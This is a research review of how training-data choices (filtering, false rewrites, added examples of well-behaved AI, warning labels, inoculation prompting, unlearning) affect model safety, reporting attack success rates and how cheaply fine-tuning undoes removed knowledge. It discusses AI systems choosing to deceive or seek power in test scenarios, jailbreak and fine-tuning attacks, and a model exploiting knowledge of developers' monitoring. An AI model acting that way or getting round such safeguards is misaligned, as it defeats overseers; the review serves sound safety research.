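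These were tiny models trained on sentences made from templates, so the percentages won't carry over to real systems. The problem doesn't depend on model size, though. A rewrite can remove insults from a text and keep its information, but it can't do the same for a poison recipe, because the information is what makes the recipe harmful.

### Making the text false

A rewrite can also keep the topic but change the facts. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching their filtered models false biology would protect them more than removal alone.

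The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two false versions of a collection of 24,453 documents. For the subtle version, they told it to swap numbers, names and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The cruder version filled the documents with irrelevant school biology. In its sample passage, the anthrax bacterium becomes "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed the false documents into the data for the last stage of training.

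Training models on false biology documents as well as removing the harmful text showed no clear benefit over removal alone. In a later attack that fine-tuned the models on real papers, those trained on the false documents improved a little more slowly on multiple-choice questions. The false documents didn't help against other attacks, and they often raised the models' scores on the biology tests.

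Oddly, models trained on false biology scored better on biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess answers from clues in the questions. If so, the models hadn't learned anything dangerous, and the better scores were partly due to flaws in the tests.

Their other explanation is that the errors didn't fit together, because Claude falsified each document separately. If one document describes the colonies of a bacterium as orange and the next describes them as blue, training on both doesn't push a model toward either color. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs with synthetic documents, and O'Brien and colleagues think that a carefully designed collection might still work.

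They tried something similar with harmful requests in general. Claude rewrote harmful answers so that they still complied but gave instructions that wouldn't work, and the team fine-tuned two of the Safety Pretraining project's models on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuning was largely ineffective against the team's attacks.

Replacing harmful text with false information would have a serious drawback even if it worked. A model that has learned false bacteriology will give a medical student a wrong answer about anthrax, whereas one that has never read about anthrax may reply that it doesn't know.

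### Adding good examples

A developer can also leave the bad text in place and add better text. *Alignment Pretraining* compares this with removal, using text about AI. Many stories and articles on the web show AI systems deceiving people or seizing power, and the paper's hypothesis is that a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave.

The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

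Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions below but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
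| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it required no filtering. The result for the second set of questions matters most, because a model could do well on the first set by remembering what the AI did in a matching story. Adding good examples and also removing the discussion of AI did about as well as adding the examples alone.

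The harm from bad examples is harder to judge. A model that picked answers at random would choose the worse option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The figures show that ordinary web text does little to make a model prefer the better option, and that a small number of good examples can create that preference. They don't show that ordinary web text inclines a model to seek power.

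The good examples address the subject directly, and many describe an AI that considers the bad action and explains why it chose the other one. These resemble refutation texts, which state a misconception before correcting it. The filtered text contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice, so the model trained on it had little to learn from.

These results show what a model chooses in a two-option question, which is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a real opportunity to behave badly. The benefit did survive instruction and preference tuning. After that tuning, with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The good examples also lowered the model's average score on seven general tests by about four percentage points.

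Good examples also worked when a model read them only after its ordinary pretraining. The team trained this model on another billion tokens, half of them from the good examples. After the same tuning, and without the special prompt, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read such examples throughout. Developers can therefore train an existing model on good examples, whereas a pretraining filter only works if it runs before the model reads the text.

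## What does a model learn from warning labels and commentary?

A developer can label a harmful page instead of rewriting it, leaving its words unchanged. Such labels are good at controlling how a model writes. A model trained on abusive sentences labelled "bad" and ordinary ones labelled "good" produces much less abuse when its prompt starts with "good". But labels have been far worse at controlling what a model treats as true. Models trained on documents that open with a warning that the contents are false have mostly still asserted those contents.

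### Good and bad labels

Training a model to write differently under different labels is called conditional training. Korbak and colleagues tested it by pretraining small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. They found that labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

They then had each model write 4,096 short texts, and a classifier estimated how likely each text was to be toxic. The average estimate was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much, for conditional training with the "good" label. The labelled model was also slightly better at guessing the last word of a passage. Filtering had the second-lowest toxicity. But in two other tasks, avoiding personal details and following a style guide for Python code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method the team tried.

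The classifier that scored these texts had also chosen the training labels, so the model may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes, such as any tendency to misclassify African American English as abuse.

Labels worked best when the model read them throughout pretraining. On personal details, where a lower score is better, the model with labels from the start scored 0.0013. Models that first read unlabelled text scored 0.0018 if the labels covered the last half of training and 0.0023 if they covered only the last tenth. In another test, a second language model wrote prompts meant to provoke bad text and improved them over ten rounds. The labelled model scored much better than the ordinary one, but its scores worsened with every round and showed no sign of levelling off.

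Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote their labels in plain English and used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They scored samples of 2,000 tokens for toxicity with Perspective. They then added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the start of most of the toxic samples, and one such as "This is a non-toxic post" to the start of most of the least toxic ones. They left about 65% of the samples unlabelled.

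Models trained with toxicity labels and prompted with a non-toxic label were 61% less likely than ordinarily trained models to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25. Filtering reduced that likelihood by only 17%, even with harmless samples replacing the deleted ones. The models trained with labels were also slightly better at recognising offensive text, an ability that filtering can damage.

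Most of this benefit depended on the label being in the prompt. Without it, the reduction fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved. A company that runs its own chatbot can add the label to every prompt, but it can't make people who download the model do so.

These labels also describe tone, not truth. In one example, the prompt ends partway through a woman's assertion about all African Americans. The ordinary model continues with an insult, while the model with the non-toxic label has her say that African Americans in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals" in voting rights, which is polite but not obviously true.

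### Avoiding the warning tag

Maini and colleagues use their warning tag while the model is writing, rather than in the prompt. They check how likely the model is to produce the tag next, and steer it away from text that makes the tag likely.

Safe Beam Search modifies a standard way of generating text in which a program keeps several partial versions and extends each one token at a time. Suppose a model is continuing "If your neighbour's dog barks all night, you should", and the program keeps only one version at each step.

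| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag would follow | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| poison | 0.40 | 0.30 | Dropped |
| talk | 0.25 | 0.02 | Chosen |
| threaten | 0.20 | 0.12 | Dropped |
| call | 0.15 | 0.01 | Passes the tag check, but is less probable than "talk" |

The program first drops the two candidates with the highest tag probabilities, "poison" and "threaten", then chooses the more probable of the other two words. An ordinary search would have chosen "poison". Because the program always drops half the candidates, it would discard two words even if all four were harmless, and it would still choose one if all four were dangerous.

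The table below gives attack success rates with and without this search. The safety-pretrained model was trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons.

| When tested | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with tag avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight after pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further tuning on school mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

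The fall from 23.0% to 8.3% is larger than the effect of any single kind of rewritten text. The method requires some extra computation because the program has to look one token ahead for every candidate.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, that model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model trained with the tag since pretraining. They conclude that late labels are brittle. But the 8% figure appears to be for the full system, which was also trained on the rewritten pages, while they describe the other model's pretraining as standard. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rewriting. Korbak and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, and it also favours early labels.

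### A verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues point out that Maini and colleagues place their tags at random, so a tag can come before the sentence it is meant to flag. They add that the tags are much less effective without the special search. Their own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, always puts the label after the text it describes, so the model has to evaluate a passage to predict its label.

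One training method cuts each document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage at its end, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. Each "unsafe" label is followed by the marker that normally ends a text, which trains the model to stop writing there. The labels give no reasons, so they are closer to a film rating than to commentary. The instruction-tuning examples contain the same kind of labels, one on the user's request and others throughout the response.

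Li and colleagues first tested adding verdicts in their invented world of drugs and side effects, where removal often failed because models could work out dangerous answers from the harmless sentences. Adding verdicts to the filtered text reduced the attack success rate from 30.6% to 7.6% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer, and from 43.2% to 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%, about the same as with removal alone. The model can presumably still work out which drug causes heart failure, but it has learned to stop before giving the answer.

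The team then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages with verdicts. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the model complied with 7% of the harmful requests in a separate test. The released Safety Pretraining model complied with more than 60% after the same fine-tuning, even with its tag-avoiding search.

The 7% rate depends on two precautions that only the developer can take. The developer mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and starts every response with the marker that opens a verdict. Without them, the rate rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning. The method therefore suits companies that fine-tune models for customers, but it does little to protect open-weight models.

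Introducing the verdicts in pretraining also made the model better at spotting harm. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that saw verdicts only in later training, although a slightly larger share of the responses it flagged were safe. Models that saw verdicts only in later training improved quickly with size, so Li and colleagues suggest that a large model might need verdicts in only the last part of its pretraining text.

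### Asking for the bad behaviour

Training examples can teach a bad habit along with a good one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that are playful, as intended, but too short. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, here "be brief", to each training example and leaves it out when people use the model.

This works because training changes a model most when the text is unexpected. If the instruction raises the probability of a short answer from 0.1 to 0.8 (these numbers are also invented), the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.22, and the model learns much less about being brief. The instruction doesn't make playfulness any more likely, so the model still learns to be playful.

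Two October 2025 papers on the method share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The one that studies writing style tested almost exactly this case, using half of a set of 3,372 instructions for training and half for evaluation. The model became almost as playful as one trained without the extra instruction and learned almost none of the brevity. Results with other pairs of traits were less clear-cut. If an instruction makes the original model show a trait more strongly than the training examples do, training can push the model away from that trait.

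The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studied a more worrying habit. Models fine-tuned on computer code with security holes can start to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When the training examples carried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the fine-tuned model didn't do this under ordinary prompts. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back. Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back, presumably because that prompt resembled the training setting. Developers who use this method therefore have to worry about innocent prompts as well as hostile ones.

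Despite its name, the method has little in common with inoculating human readers, because it gives the model no reasons to reject the behaviour.

### Documents marked false

Warning a model that a document's contents are false might let it read misinformation safely, and *Believe It or Not* tested several versions of such a warning. The researchers had a language model write documents that treat a false claim as true, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 of them, and asked it questions to see whether its answers reflected the claim. The claims ranged from obviously false ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, to more plausible ones, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

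| Marking | Effect on belief in the claims |
| --- | --- |
| General warning above each document | Weaker for obviously false claims, little or no change for plausible ones |
| Warning that also lists the false parts | The same |
| Warning inside a training conversation | The same, and slightly more effective in the user's message than in the response |
| Instruction above each document to pretend the claims are true | None for obviously false claims, and weaker for the rest on one of the tests |
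| The same instruction above a training conversation | None for any of the claims |

Making the warning more conspicuous didn't help either. One warning described the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and models still learned the plausible claims. When the researchers asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false, but training on them changed its answers anyway.

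Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with often absurd claims. One set of about 10,000 documents described how the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and included online arguments about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Each document had long warnings before and after it that everything in it was false. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these documents called the claim fictional in 22% of its answers, the same share as a model trained without the warnings. Across four sets of claims, the average was about 9% with warnings and 15% without. The difference may be noise, but the warnings clearly didn't help.

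Penman also describes an earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, who named this effect "negation neglect" and found that it extends to behaviour. A model fine-tuned on examples of misbehaviour marked as forbidden adopted the behaviour nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the mark.

So asking for bad behaviour during training protects a model, while forbidding it hardly does. This is probably because "be brief" makes a short answer more predictable, and "bad" does the same for an insult, so the model can attribute the text to the label. A statement that nothing in a document is true doesn't make it easier to predict that Sheeran spent £4 million, so the model has to learn that detail itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warnings in *Believe It or Not* summarised the false story in advance, which should have made it easier to predict, and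 they still failed. The researchers suspect that an instruction to pretend leads the model to learn the claims as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers.

Penman's own solution leaves the documents unmarked and changes the training process. A small additional network adjusts each update to the model's parameters so that the model answers as if someone had told it beforehand that the document was fiction. With this network, the model called the claims fictional in 76% to 94% of its answers, depending on the set, and the effect lasted through further training on documents that worked against it. The model's general ability stayed about the same. Training the network took roughly 190 hours of processor time on specialised chips, but a developer can reuse it on new documents for the same model.

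These warnings all sit at the edges of a document, while the notes in the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf* address individual sentences and usually supply the correct facts. The warning that Penman quotes doesn't name the real winner of the race. People rely less on a retracted claim if the correction offers a replacement, and it would be worth testing whether models do too.

### Teaching the truth afterwards

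A developer who discovers false claims in the training text can also train the model on true ones. Tian and Rizoiu fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, and then on the true versions. Afterward, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons.

The corrected model then had to use this knowledge in a card game. A program shows eight cities and asks the model seven questions, each about whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. It then picks the capital based on the model's answers. The program chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With a model that had the same extra training but had never read the false statements, it chose correctly 88.4% of the time. The program rarely picked the false capital, because the corrected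 model's answers had become close to random.

The damage was much smaller when the model had read the false statements alongside the true ones rather than in place of them. After correction, the model was right 82.7% of the time. This gives some support to keeping the truth next to the falsehood from the start, as a good annotated text does, although the result comes from one model and three training runs.

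Tian and Rizoiu also studied real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact 183 people faced legal action of some kind over the fires, and police had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on corrected versions. These corrections were rewrites, so the comparison doesn't test notes, but a further experiment shows that a note would have to correct the main falsehood, the claim of arson arrests, and not just the number. Models trained on the right number with the wrong wording, 24 people "arrested for arson", still asserted arson arrests in 58% of their answers, while models trained on the wrong number with the right wording never did.

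Putting the correction in the prompt worked much better. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the difference between the kinds of legal action in their questions, the models trained on the false posts didn't mention arson arrests in any of their 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

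## Does a model have to see harmful text to learn to refuse?

A model trained only on clean text might not recognise a harmful request, just as someone learning a foreign language can repeat a swear word without realising that it is one. To refuse harmful requests, a model has to tell them from harmless ones, and a filter may have removed the examples that would have taught it the difference. This could explain why the Safety Pretraining model trained only on safe pages was slightly worse at refusing than the one trained on the raw web.

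The evidence that a model has to see harmful text to learn to refuse is fairly good for abusive language but weak for specialised subjects such as medicine. In one experiment, a model refused more reliably because it had never learned the subject.

### What toxicity filters do to recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing pages that scored above various toxicity thresholds. The models trained on the most heavily filtered versions generated the least toxic text, but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. The best results at identifying it came from training on data passed through an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

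Strict filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the inverse filter deleted 8% of C4 and raised the average score by 1.7%, while an ordinary filter that deleted 5% lowered it by 0.7%. Toxic pages may contain more good writing than one would expect. In another collection the team studied, books scored unusually high for both profanity and quality.

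These results concern recognition, which is only half of the argument. A model could identify every insult correctly and still write one when asked.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added abusive text to the training data. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who put safety verdicts into pretraining text.) They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text, in five-percentage-point steps. They expected models trained on more 4chan posts to be ruder at first, but wanted to know whether a developer could correct those models more easily afterwards.

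They had a geometric reason to think so. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers define. Models have more concepts than numbers, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure how badly concept i overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

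Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent toxicity, cooking and football. If the three lines are 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If toxicity and cooking are only 20 degrees apart and football is 80 degrees from both, football has an entanglement of 0.17, while toxicity and cooking each have 0.94. Pushing this model away from toxicity would also push it away from cooking. If toxicity were in football's position, a developer could suppress it with little effect on the other two.

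The team first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence with four numbers. When some kinds were rare in the training data, the directions representing them were more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of the rare kinds made their directions about as entangled as the others. Toxicity might likewise be more entangled in a model whose training data contains little of it.

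Results from the language models gave some support to this. Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to detect toxic statements. They trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. More usefully, the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy.

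The team also listed the words closest to each model's toxicity direction. The clean model's list included "WorldCat" and "lava", which have little to do with abuse. The 4chan model's list included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jews". The direction may therefore partly represent the people 4chan abuses. If so, steering a model away from it could also make the model avoid mentioning those people.

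### How well steering worked

The main test used steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 heads that detect toxicity best away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen's prompts concern minorities and other groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished texts chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored the outputs from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering damaged the model.

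| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its score on ToxiGen was less than half the clean model's, and its loss barely rose. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, more than twice the rise in the clean model.

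The same steering strength damages the 4chan model more than the clean model, so comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model both give a loss of just under 2.9. At that loss, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. The 4chan model does have an advantage, but it depends on the test and on how much damage to the model the developer will accept.

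On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan posts in the training text rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Preference training produced a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.86 for the clean model, 27.45 with 10% 4chan, 26.88 with 15% and 29.34 with 20%. After instruction tuning alone, the mixtures differed by less than two points.

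The clean model was also trained on some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 2% of C4 is toxic. The experiment therefore compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot, and it doesn't show what happens to a model trained on none.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Most of these tests measure rudeness. In the one test of harmful requests, Li and colleagues used an automatic search for strings of characters that make a model comply. The search succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 10% 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance, and at that strength the 4chan model is also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment is good evidence that training on abusive text makes abusive output easier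 to suppress, but it provides little evidence about refusals.

A model that is better at recognising harmful text also does not always behave more safely. Sam and colleagues varied when a model starts reading rewritten harmful pages and refusals, and trained probes to tell safe web pages from harmful ones. The probes did best on models that had read this material from the start, especially when it came with warning tags. These models were the safest only with the tag-avoiding search, so recognition seems to help most when something in the system acts on it.

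The same models learned these lessons from rewritten pages that describe harm without repeating it, so models don't need raw abuse to learn them. The lessons also didn't make the models overcautious. With ordinary generation, models that started early complied with slightly more harmless requests than the others.

### Refusing questions about medicine

Rathi and Radford tested refusals directly in models that had learned very little medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in a single sentence and to answer other requests normally. They then asked the models new questions of both kinds and had another language model count the refusals.

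The model that had read placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused other questions hardly more often. The model trained by loss masking, which had still read the medical words as context, refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing harmless questions on other subjects almost as often as medical ones, so it had learned to refuse without learning which questions to refuse.

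The form of the refusals may partly explain the problem with document filtering. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few of the other questions. The placeholder model still refused medical questions much more often than the unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford attribute the result to familiarity. If the word "insulin" never appeared in a model's pretraining data, a question about insulin can register as unfamiliar, and refusal training only has to link that unfamiliarity to refusal. Toxic text doesn't provide this signal because its words are familiar from harmless text. The explanation also fits the weaker result for loss masking, since the medical words were not new to that model.

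Models that recognise strange material can still be poor at telling one kind from another, however. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But probes on the token-filtered models were much worse than those on the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers ran this second test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so larger ones may do better.

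Often this wouldn't matter, because a model that has learned about neither subject can't usefully answer questions about either. It would matter to a developer who wants the model to refuse questions about making a virus more dangerous but refer people who ask about vaccines to a doctor. The model might also refuse questions about any unfamiliar subject. The harmless questions in the test were everyday requests, so the results don't show whether the model would refuse to discuss a rare language or an obscure craft.

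In this experiment, a model could learn to refuse medical questions without reading about medicine, but it needed examples of those questions.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues noticed the same conflict. Removing text about dangerous biology had worked well for them, but other teams had found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack. They suggest that both findings are right because removal works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training text, but doesn't give lasting protection against propensities such as rudeness. Propensities require no particular facts, and a model may need to understand them to resist them. This resembles the difference between the methods in the bird flu papers and the prejudices in *Mein Kampf*.

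To test the part about propensities, the team attacked two of the Safety Pretraining project's models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful pages. In the first attack, they fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. On average, filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to this attack.

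The second attack was few-shot prompting, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before making the real request. The filtered models were much more vulnerable to it than the unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a later form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, protected the models better than filtering did.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't settle it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such small models may be a poor guide to large ones. Their judge scored answers partly on how well they fulfilled the request, so the scores reflect both willingness and ability. They also tested the two halves of the hypothesis on different models, with different attacks and measures. A cleaner experiment would train two models of the same design, one without text on a technical subject and the other without abusive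 text, and then give both the same refusal training.

### Results that strain the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, removing a technical subject shouldn't make refusals on that subject harder to teach. Results from the placeholder model support this strongly, and those from the document-filtered model support it less strongly. The hypothesis also implies that removing examples of bad behaviour shouldn't do much to prevent that behaviour. Results from models trained only on safe pages fit this second prediction, but some other results don't.

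The most awkward result comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which O'Brien also co-wrote. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text clearly reduced the share of bad choices, though adding good examples reduced it more. Removal therefore changed a propensity, the AI's tendency to deceive people or seek power.

The hypothesis could be revised to say that removal works when a limited, recognisable set of documents teaches the fact or habit. A model can put together an insult from words that appear everywhere, but its idea of how an AI behaves may come mainly from text about AI, which a keyword list can find. This revision keeps O'Brien and colleagues' reason for their distinction, though it means that removal could work on some propensities. Rathi and Radford similarly think their results probably extend to removing stories about misbehaving AI.

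The same study also contains evidence that bad examples can help. After instruction and preference tuning, the model that had read extra stories of badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that later training can more easily target behaviour the model already represents clearly. But when they added bad examples only near the end of training, the harm could last through the later tuning. A developer who adds harmful text late in training to make a model safer could therefore make it less safe.

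*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that cleaning up toxic text before training also made models substantially less toxic, with negligible effect on their performance in other tasks, but the writing became blander, with less sarcasm and emotion. This contradicts a strong version of the hypothesis, in which data treatment can't affect propensities at all. O'Brien and colleagues defend a version about whether the improvement survives an attack, and lower toxicity in ordinary use doesn't show that it does.

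*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against both harmful capabilities and harmful propensities. This is compatible with the hypothesis if such work includes adding good examples and explanations, which have reduced harmful propensities more than removing harmful text has.

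Removal might still help with a bad propensity indirectly, by taking away knowledge the behaviour depends on. *Alignment Pretraining* gives the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A model that had read them could more easily work out when developers were monitoring it. Leaving them out might make a model's deception easier to catch, though it wouldn't make the model honest.

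## How cheaply can removed knowledge be restored?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the material its developer left out. Filtering can only make this harder, and researchers measure how much harder by the amount of further training a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. In the experiments so far, the computing has cost less than $100, though suitable training text could cost far more.

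### Why unlearning comes undone

Unlearning changes a model's answers much more than it changes the knowledge stored in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who call the result a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a three-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned it on a small part of that set. The model then recovered many of the other facts. It can't have learned these from the new training text, so they must still have been in its weights. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless instructions was enough to make most unlearned models recover facts.

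In biosecurity, too, models that had unlearned a set of biomedical articles regained some of the knowledge in them after fine-tuning on harmless general text (*BLUR*, 2025). They regained more when that text overlapped more with what they had unlearned. Fine-tuning on harmless text can't restore knowledge a model never learned, so *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the standard for unlearning. Unlearned models tend to fall short of it.

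*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how removed knowledge can be restored. Suppose a model answers a question about a virus correctly 80% of the time, and unlearning cuts this to 1%. Correct answers are now rare, but their content may be unchanged. Later training then only has to make them common again. The theory covers knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet explain the recovery of knowledge from pretraining.

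Some unlearning is harder to reverse. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics, and the researchers then retrained the model on two of them. On the other three, the model answered only 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. These were small sets of facts, and a whole subject such as virology is probably harder to unlearn.

Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took about two-thirds as many training tokens as undoing document filtering, a third as many as undoing loss masking, and a thirteenth as many as undoing the replacement of medical tokens with placeholders. Yet before this retraining, the RMU model had been much worse than the filtered models at predicting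 medical papers. A model's initial performance on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much training it takes to restore the knowledge.

### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on documents about the unwanted biology, mostly scientific papers. The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, more than ten times as long as the best models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

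The researchers stopped the attack after 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this figure as the most training needed to restore the lost performance.

Fine-tuning on harmless text (Wikipedia articles) did not change the filtered models' biology scores, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Can Native Safety Travel?* after fine-tuning on school mathematics. A filtered model's score on the biology test without visible options went from 24.6% to 25.2% (guessing gives 25%). A different model that had unlearned biology with RMU went from 28.1% to 36.3%.

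Measured against pretraining, the attack on the filtered models was tiny:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The attack uses one token of further training for every 1,800 tokens of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack takes close to 10 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. At $5 an hour this is about $50, and they put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 hours on the slightly older H100.

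The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They argue that good training text is harder to get. Their attack documents came from a research project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, so they infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Those documents were a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which should be harder to assemble.

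This reply is convincing for knowledge that only a few specialists could recognise and collect, but weaker for subjects with a large open literature. A collection also has to be assembled only once, and if it leaks, the next attacker needs only computing power. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection affects the success of the attack.

### Viral proteins for under $80

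For protein models, a shortage of data does little to stop someone from restoring removed knowledge, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues' filter lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models. On a test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, for example, removing the viral proteins lowered the score by 1.6 percentage points for a model with 150 million parameters and by 2.8 for one with 3 billion.

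The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the computation this took in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations each). The cost in the last row is the team's estimate, and the other costs use the same rate.

| Parameters | Computation | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 15 cents |
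| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
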